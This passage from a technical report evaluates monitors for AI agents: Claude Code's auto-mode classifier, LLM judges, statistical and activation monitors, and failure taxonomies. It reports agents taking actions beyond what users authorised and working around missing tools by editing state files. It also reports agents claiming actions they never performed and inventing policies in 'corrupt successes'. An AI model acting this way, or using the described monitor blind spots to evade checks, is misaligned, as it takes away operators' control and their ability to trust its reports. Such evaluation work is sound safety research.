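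Anthropic has since given the classifier more evidence. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent, and Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running commands that might destroy it. The classifier treats a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action. But the instruction can be lost when the agent's history is shortened to save space, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

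### What each stage misses

Anthropic's results for the March version show the effect of the second stage.

| Stage | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received. It kept about 89% of the overeager ones and 96% of the leaks. The formula therefore gives a recall of 0.934 × 0.89, or 83%, on overeager actions. The second stage missed more of these actions than the first.

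In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified what the user had consented to. One user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

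The 17% miss rate is rough because it rests on 52 actions, and measuring it to within 3 percentage points would take about 600. The first-stage rate of 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample also came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it may leave out subtler ones that nobody noticed. The leak figure is more precise, with a range of roughly 4% to 7%, but it was measured on invented leak attempts.

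Most of auto mode's blocks may still be false alarms. If one in 1,000 checked actions were overeager, about 17% of blocks would be justified, compared with about 1% for the first stage alone. Auto mode can tolerate this because a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. But false alarms also make the number of blocks a poor measure of success. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, a customer, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is working. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would also have a 10% chance of a block.

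### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first outside test, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts about managing servers and software. The user's aim was clear, but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. These prompts were much harder than Anthropic's ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't contradict the 17%.

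The classifier's recall was 29.7% on the unauthorised actions it checked and 19% on all unauthorised actions. By the two-stage formula, only about 64% of the unauthorised actions can have reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third. The actions it didn't check were mostly or entirely edits to project files, which auto mode's rules exempt. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing the system's state files directly. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked.

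A second test shows why a judge that reads only text can fail however carefully it reasons. For example, the command `make clean && make` rebuilds a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins. It had no basis for telling them apart, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

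Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what it changes. The judge then reads a short report of the effects. If the judge refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The researchers replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent and judge model. On tasks they had designed around harm that the command's text doesn't reveal, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On 682 broader tasks from an existing benchmark, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, which is probably closer to what an operator would gain because those tasks weren't designed around such hidden harm.

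Caper's report adds little delay. In a version outside Claude Code, the median wait for a verdict was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the isolated copy added about half a second to each approved command. The judge cost more than the agent, at $0.0135 per task against $0.0053, because the agent ran on a cheap model. The method only works for commands whose effects can stay inside the copy. An airline couldn't try out a real cancellation this way unless its booking system had a test mode.

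### Comparison with human approval

In the August 2026 test with paid testers, auto mode stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, just six more than auto mode alone. A tired reviewer who sees every action adds almost nothing as a second check. Asking reviewers for approval less often might not fix this, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

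Anthropic's other comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm. Since the comparison covers only flagged sessions, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

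Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the repository and stricter rules on data, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% does not replace the 17%, which was measured on different actions.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. According to the current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

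Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said the feature might slightly increase token use, cost and delay, but gave no figures. Since August, Anthropic has paid for the classifier's tokens on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Companies on Enterprise plans, and customers who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still pay for separate classifier calls, according to Anthropic's documentation. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers instead check the action as part of the agent's own request, so there is no separate call to bill. Operators who build their own similar system should expect to pay the full overhead.

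### What happens with a weaker judge

Dubey tested escalation for ordinary agent failures such as loops and goal drift. The statistical monitor scored every step, and a judge checked the suspicious ones. This part of the study used simulated telemetry, which a program generated without running an agent. The results can show how the two stages interact, but not how well they would work in a real deployment.

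Dubey first simulated escalation to a judge with an assumed recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per check. Escalation kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, with 8% of the calls. Dubey later tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from recorded runs and measured a recall of 0.548 and a false-alarm rate of 0.052. With those values in the simulation, escalation kept 43% of the detection with 6% of the calls.

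| Judge | Recall per check | False-alarm rate per check | Judge calls, compared with every step | Detection kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 0.90 | 0.02 | 8% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, measured | 0.548 | 0.052 | 6% | 43% |

The formula predicts most of this drop. The measured recall is 61% of the assumed recall, and 61% of 82% is 50%. Low recall does more harm under escalation because the judge gets fewer chances to notice a failure than if it read every step. Judging every step with this model would catch more failures but would hardly be usable. With a 5.2% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about two thirds of healthy 20-step runs if its errors were independent.

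The recall estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an older, inexpensive model, and a 2026 judge might do better. Operators should test the judge on recorded failures before relying on a calculation like the one above.

The judge and the monitor also missed different types of failure. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context, where a tool had returned damaged or wrong content. The monitor caught every corrupted run in the same recordings, which is unusual, since it missed most corrupted results in several of Dubey's other datasets.

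Dubey takes the difference as an argument for using both, but it matters how an operator combines them. If the judge must confirm every alarm, the system catches at most 18% of the corrupted runs, even though the monitor alone caught them all. The judge can detect goal drift only in runs the monitor sends to it, and no monitor of this kind detected slow drift.

An operator could instead accept some of the cheap monitor's alarms without asking the judge to confirm them. For example, the judge need not check an alarm about a tool result in a form the tool cannot return, because it usually misses such faults. To catch slow drift, the judge could read the run every ten steps, whether or not the monitor had flagged it. This would cost more than using the judge only after an alarm, but it would cover a failure that the monitor can't detect.

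### Sampling, selective judging and parallel judging

**Sampling.** An operator can send a random share of finished runs to the judge. Reading 5% of runs costs 5% as much as reading them all, but a judge with 80% recall then catches only 4% of failures. Sampling misses nearly every rare failure and can't prevent the ones it catches, because those runs have already finished. It is useful for finding faults that recur. If a change to the agent's prompt causes a mistake in 2% of runs, a 5% sample of 10,000 runs should contain about ten examples.

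Sampling is also the way to find out what the first stage misses, which is why OpenAI sends its reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its detectors did not flag. The sample may have to be large. In the example at the start, the first stage sends 80 of 1,000 runs to the judge and leaves five failures among the other 920. At that rate, an operator would have to sample about 550 unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one failure. An operator who samples 5% of unflagged runs would need about 12,000 runs in total to get a sample that size. A judge with a 10% false-alarm rate would also flag about 55 healthy runs in the sample, which a person would need to sort out.

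**Judging only risky actions.** Auto mode reviews only actions that aren't on a list of exemptions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go outside it, for example to run a command with wider permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews these requests in place of the user, and either approves them or refuses them with a reason.

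This costs little when most work stays inside the sandbox, but the judge never reviews harm done there. OpenAI's developer guide, *Auto-review*, states that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the boundary. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests happens within the workspace and would not reach the reviewer.

Selective judging also misses most ordinary failures, because search loops, invented fees and early stops involve no risky call. At the airline desk, a judge that checks only charges and cancellations could stop the agent from cancelling the return leg, but it would let the agent confirm a flight change it never made. If the judge also checked the final message, it might catch that false confirmation, which would add one judge call per run.

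**Judging in parallel.** Running the judge while the agent continues removes the wait but doesn't reduce the number of judge calls, and the agent may take an irreversible action before the judge can stop it.

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence on late review from their tests of YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of what changed after each command and lets it undo the changes. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 dangerous tasks where the agent undid something, and in 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. Overall, 35.3% of the 102 tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper, which judges the changes before they become permanent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because YoloFS relies on the agent to review its own work while Caper uses a separate judge. Undoing changes also can't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent to another server.

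An operator can avoid much of this loss by letting the agent continue with lookups and drafts while the judge runs, and pausing it only before an action that it can't undo. If the judge usually finishes during the lookups, the customer will rarely notice the check.

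## Which failures the monitors cover and how the tests overstate it

To predict what a monitor will miss, an operator needs a list of the ways agents fail and a separate result for each.

### Lists of failure types

Several recent studies use MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which covers systems where a team of agents shares a task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read a fairly small sample of 150 recorded runs and sort the problems into 14 failure modes. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 runs from seven systems with these modes, and the estimates of how common each mode is come from those labels.

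| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against the stated reasoning |
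| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

The shares are percentages of the labelled failures, not of all runs. They also changed between versions of the paper, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes earlier figures of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

MAST labels whole runs, while *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels individual steps in 148 runs where agents researched questions on the web or fixed software bugs. Four annotators with debugging experience found 841 errors, nearly six per run. *TRAIL* groups errors into reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last group includes rate limits, timeouts and missing files, which MAST leaves out.

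Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors in TRAIL. The set-up probably raised that share, because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. The annotators rated about 44% of the formatting and instruction errors as low impact, so a judge could find a large share of TRAIL's errors and still miss the ones that ruined the task.

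The best of the eight language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% at finding errors in the research runs and 5.0% in the bug-fixing runs, on a measure that requires both the right step and the right type of error. Results varied widely by error type. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.70 on goal deviation, while o1 and the models that don't reason before answering scored 0.05 or less. Almost every model scored zero on lost context.

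Length was part of the difficulty. Bug-fixing runs averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them at all. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges may do considerably better.

A successor, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), covers teams where each agent has private information. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, such as a team never discovering that one of its members could do the job. A monitor that covers every MAST mode could therefore still miss failures in a team whose agents belong to different companies. Three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations) assume a shared process, so they don't apply when each agent holds its own context.

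A failure mode can also be a poor alarm signal if it is common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. If 5% of runs failed, about 6% of alarms for repetition would come from failed runs. Incorrect verification was more informative, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, which would raise that share to about 20%. But the monitor would have to detect that the agent's check was wrong, which is much harder than counting repeated calls.

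### What each kind of monitor has detected

The table summarises the results by failure type. "Works" means a monitor caught most cases in at least one test. "Partly" means it caught about half, ranked runs only moderately well, or worked only under narrow conditions. "Fails" means it caught few cases or ranked runs about as well as chance. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far gives a result for that combination, though others may have tested it.

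| Failure | LLM judge | Rules and checks | Statistical monitor | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Works: *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Works: Dubey | Works: Dubey | – |
| Cascade of tool errors | – | – | Works: Dubey | – |
| Abrupt goal drift | Works: Dubey | – | Works: Dubey | – |
| Slow goal drift | – | – | Fails: Dubey | – |
| Malformed tool result | Fails: Dubey | Partly: Dubey | Partly: Dubey | – |
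| Plausible but wrong tool result | Fails: Dubey | Fails: Dubey | Fails: Dubey | – |
| Invented or wrong statement | Fails: Mohammadi | Works: Dubey | Fails: Dubey | Partly: Naagarajan and Streif |
| Early stop | Fails: Naagarajan and Streif | Partly: Dubey | Partly: Naagarajan and Streif | Partly: Naagarajan and Streif |
| False success | Fails: Advani | – | Works: Advani | – |
| Action beyond the request | Partly: Anthropic, Ji and colleagues | Works: Wang and colleagues | Partly: Dubey | – |
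| Broken rule, right outcome | Works: Mohammadi | Partly: Huang and colleagues | – | – |
| Poor coordination between agents | Fails: Deshpande and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Harm spread over several runs | – | – | – | – |

The cells come from different agents, tasks and thresholds, so two monitors marked "works" may not be equally good. Many cells also rest on little evidence. For example, Dubey's loop rule stopped all five loops it was tested on, and AgentSpec's rules work for actions that the rule writers anticipated.

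No monitor does well on plausible but wrong tool results, because the evidence of the error is outside the run. Dubey's judge had 18% recall on damaged and wrong content combined, so its recall may be even lower on wrong values that look normal.

A judge seems better suited to catching slow drift than a statistical monitor, since it can compare the agent's latest step with the original request. But the only results broken down by failure type are Dubey's, and they cover just 21 cases of drift in general, so they are weak evidence about slow drift.

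Naagarajan and Streif's keyword search for early stops had an AUROC of only 0.594, even though an agent that stops early often says that it is handing the customer to a human. A check for repeated tool calls did slightly worse, at 0.570, since an agent that gives up has usually not been looping.

Activations detected early stops better, but on the smaller set of runs they were even better at detecting wrong changes to the database. The AUROC was 0.902 for failures where the agent made a wrong change and 0.763 for those where it gave up. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the score's reference included the successful runs used for comparison.

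The evidence on coordination is also weak. In TRAIL, seven of the eight judges had an F1 of 0.08 or less at detecting badly organised subtasks, while the eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.47. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed checks at handoffs between agents and matches them to several MAST modes. It calls this match conceptual, so the match doesn't show how many failures the checks catch. *LumiMAS* (2025) tests a real-time monitor for agent teams on cases including prompt injections and hallucinations, and relates these to MAST's modes. The tests focused on specification and misalignment, with little on verification.

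No monitor in the table covers harm spread over several runs, because each one checks a single step or a single run. Suppose an airline agent refunds the same customer slightly too much on ten different days. Each refund might pass a check on its own. An operator could add up refunds per customer across runs, but someone would have to anticipate that pattern first.

### Artificial faults and labels from language models

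Many of the results showing that monitors work come from tests where researchers inserted faults into otherwise healthy runs. Inserted faults can be easier to detect than natural failures. Dubey's statistical monitor did worse than chance on natural failures, and AgentForesight-7B lost most of its lead on the tasks where most failures were natural.

In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues tested judges on errors that agents made themselves. When scored only on locating the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54.6% on the research runs, close to the 54% to 60% reached by the judges trained on AFTraj-2K and TrajAD. It reached only 23.8% on the bug-fixing runs, which were about twice as long, so a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the runs it reads. TRAIL's scores are not directly comparable with those of the trained judges, because its runs often contain many errors and the models it tested had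 no special training.

Using a language model to label the test runs can inflate a judge's measured recall. If the labelling model and the judge miss the same failures, the test counts those failures as healthy runs. Suppose 100 runs fail, and the labelling model misses 20 that the judge also misses. If the judge catches 64 of the other 80, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 64%.

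Models can also assign different causes to the same failed run. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the team's final response and the correct answer, and they still attributed failures to different causes. A breakdown by failure type can therefore depend on which model assigned the types, even when all the models label the run a failure.

Even with reliable labels, a monitor may mainly be measuring transcript length. Naagarajan and Streif found that length alone had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.82 across eleven test sets. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 could therefore be much better than length alone on one set and no better on another. They recommend reporting how far a monitor exceeds the best simple baseline, so that operators can see how much it gains from reading the transcript.

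### Successful runs that broke a rule

Most of these tests use the outcome to decide whether a run was healthy. But a run can reach the right outcome by improper means. For example, the airline agent might change the flight correctly but invent a rule about refunds. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success".

They ran three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then judged every run on six criteria, using the transcript, the company's policy and information about the correct solution:

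- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were correct.
- Its claims about its own actions matched its tool calls.
- It reported data from the tools accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated preferences.
- It answered every question or explained why it could not.

Each criterion $I_j$ is 1 if the run meets it and 0 otherwise. With $U=1$ for a run that passes the benchmark, the stricter score is

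$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6,$$

so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

| Agent's model | Domain | Success rate | Success rate with all six criteria | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
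| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter score changes which model looks better. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own measure but scores clearly lower once the criteria apply. Reliability also falls, since GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without any violation.

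Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them for each model. The judge therefore rarely flagged a run wrongly, but this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the lowest rate of corrupt success. It may have judged them too leniently, or it may be a better agent than the others.

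The violations vary in seriousness, but an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund. In a few cases the benchmark caused the violation, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to carry it out. The overall range of 27% to 78% is best read as the share of successes with at least one fault, not the share that would have harmed a customer.

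The kinds of violation also differed by model. Among the airline cases, 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations concerned policy, while Mistral-Large-3 more often got data wrong, including refund calculations and flight details. GPT-5 had the largest share of mismatches between what it said and what it did, at 19%. It sometimes promised an action after the customer agreed and then never made the tool call. An operator who changes the agent's model may therefore need different checks.

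Advani uses the benchmark's result to separate corrupt success from false success, which occurs only in runs that fail. The same behaviour can occur in runs that pass and runs that fail, as GPT-5's broken promises show.

Outcome labels distort the evaluation of monitors too. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs pass, but the agent broke a rule in 27% of those. A monitor that flagged every violation would raise 162 alarms on runs that the benchmark counts as healthy. Its measured false-alarm rate would be 27%, even though those alarms were correct. A monitor trained on the same labels would learn to ignore these violations. Monitors trained on outcome labels may therefore be least useful where breaking a rule matters as much as missing the goal.

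### Naming the step that went wrong

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the faulty step, because the operator then knows where to restart the run or what to fix. The best-known test of finding that step is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a single hand-built team.

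Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed the disputed cases until they agreed.

The original study tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a run. The model read the whole run at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the run contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the step with the error. Both figures are averages over tests in which the model had the correct answer to the task and tests in which it didn't. On the hand-built team, whose runs averaged about 52 steps, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time.

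Published scores have since risen to 51.6% for the algorithm-built teams and 29.3% for the hand-built one. AgentForesight-7B's 57.69% is not comparable with these scores, for the reason given earlier.

To test how much of such accuracy requires reading the run, Naagarajan and Streif tried rules that ignore its contents and always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of SILENT-Bench runs with Llama agents, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every other method they tested on those sets, including GPT-4o as a judge.

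The main reason is how the labels were made. If no action made the correct end state unreachable, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end of the run. Some runs were also so short that locating the failure was trivial. With Llama 3.1 8B, 14 of the 34 failed airline runs had only one action. On airline runs with other agents, the rule was right only 15% of the time for Qwen and 41% for Gemma.

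In a separate set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66. When the researchers restricted their original sets to the 38 failures with a confirmed step that they could score, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% expected from random guessing. The high scores for the last step therefore reflect a labelling convention and don't show that agents usually make their decisive mistake at the end.

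The convention also makes judges look worse than they are. Mistral-Small-24B named the labelled step in 41% of the Llama 3.1 8B airline failures, and in 85% when its prompt explained that the label for an early stop is the point where the agent gives up. Much of its error had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

The share of failures with a decisive step depends heavily on the agent and the task. Replay found one in 63% of GPT-4.1's failures on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 87% of those in telecom. A late alarm could therefore rescue far fewer of these runs than the 11% figure suggests. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when the correct repair had to make the tests pass and 52.4% when the correct patch only had to fit the changed code.

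**The correction.** Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting positional lift, the accuracy of a method $f$ minus that of the best positional rule:

$$L(f) = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}.$$

The researchers select the rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that it isn't evaluated on the runs used to choose it. They average the results over many such splits. A method that always names the last step gets no credit, however high its accuracy. They then test whether the lift could be due to chance, correcting for the number of methods tested.

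The weights of some specialist models are not public, so Naagarajan and Streif applied a version of the correction to ten published Who&When results. The best positional rule was right 15.9% of the time for the algorithm-built teams and 12.1% for the hand-built one. RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B, CORRECT and CHIEF are attribution systems later than the original study. A result passes the correction if its 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

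| Method | Teams | Correct step | Lift, in points | 95% interval | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-built | 51.6% | 35.7 | 25 to 46 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the answer | Algorithm-built | 42.9% | 27.0 | 16 to 37 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Algorithm-built | 38.1% | 22.2 | 12 to 33 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, not given the answer | Algorithm-built | 37.3% | 21.4 | 11 to 32 | Yes |
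| Original study's best | Algorithm-built | 25.4% | 9.5 | −1 to 19 | No |
| CHIEF | Hand-built | 29.3% | 17.2 | 2 to 31 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Hand-built | 27.6% | 15.5 | 2 to 29 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | Hand-built | 20.7% | 8.6 | −5 to 21 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-built | 17.2% | 5.1 | −7 to 17 | No |
| Original study's best | Hand-built | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to 7 | No |

Six of the ten results survive, so later systems do seem to find real evidence in the runs. Only RAFFLES survives on both kinds of team. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the algorithm-built teams, whose runs average about nine steps, than for the long runs of the hand-built team, where even the surviving intervals almost reach zero.

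AgenTracer-8B is a useful test of whether training on artificial faults helps with natural ones. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), the labels for its training runs came from replay and injected faults. It clearly beat the positional rule on the algorithm-built teams, so some of what it learned carried over. On the hand-built team, its gain could be due to chance.

A slightly better rule, always naming the second step, was right 26.0% of the time for the algorithm-built teams, which is above the original study's best result. RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT are still much more accurate than this rule.

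Naagarajan and Streif also ran methods themselves. Six of their 30 comparisons showed a significant gain, but all six tested judges that looked for the first wrong step in a maths solution. None of the methods they ran on agents' runs showed a significant gain. The evidence for automatic attribution in agents is therefore mostly accuracies that other researchers have published, and a single small benchmark.

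Identifying a single decisive step may also be the wrong goal. In TRAIL, 81% of the 143 runs examined had errors marked in more than one place. For repairs, a short list of suspicious steps may be more useful to an operator than a single answer that is often wrong.

### Time to detection in real incidents

In real incidents, harm can continue long after the decisive step. In March 2026, an agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

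These intervals don't measure how well a monitor works. Two hours is how long the data was exposed, including any time people took to respond after noticing the problem. The delay in the Medicare case could mean that no monitor covered the agent, that a monitor missed the access, or that nobody acted on an alarm. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a more accurate judge would help only if a monitor had missed the access.

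The Medicare case also involves opening a file. This doesn't change the file's contents, so a check that compares the records before and after the run would miss it. A monitor would have to check the access against a rule about which files the agent may open.
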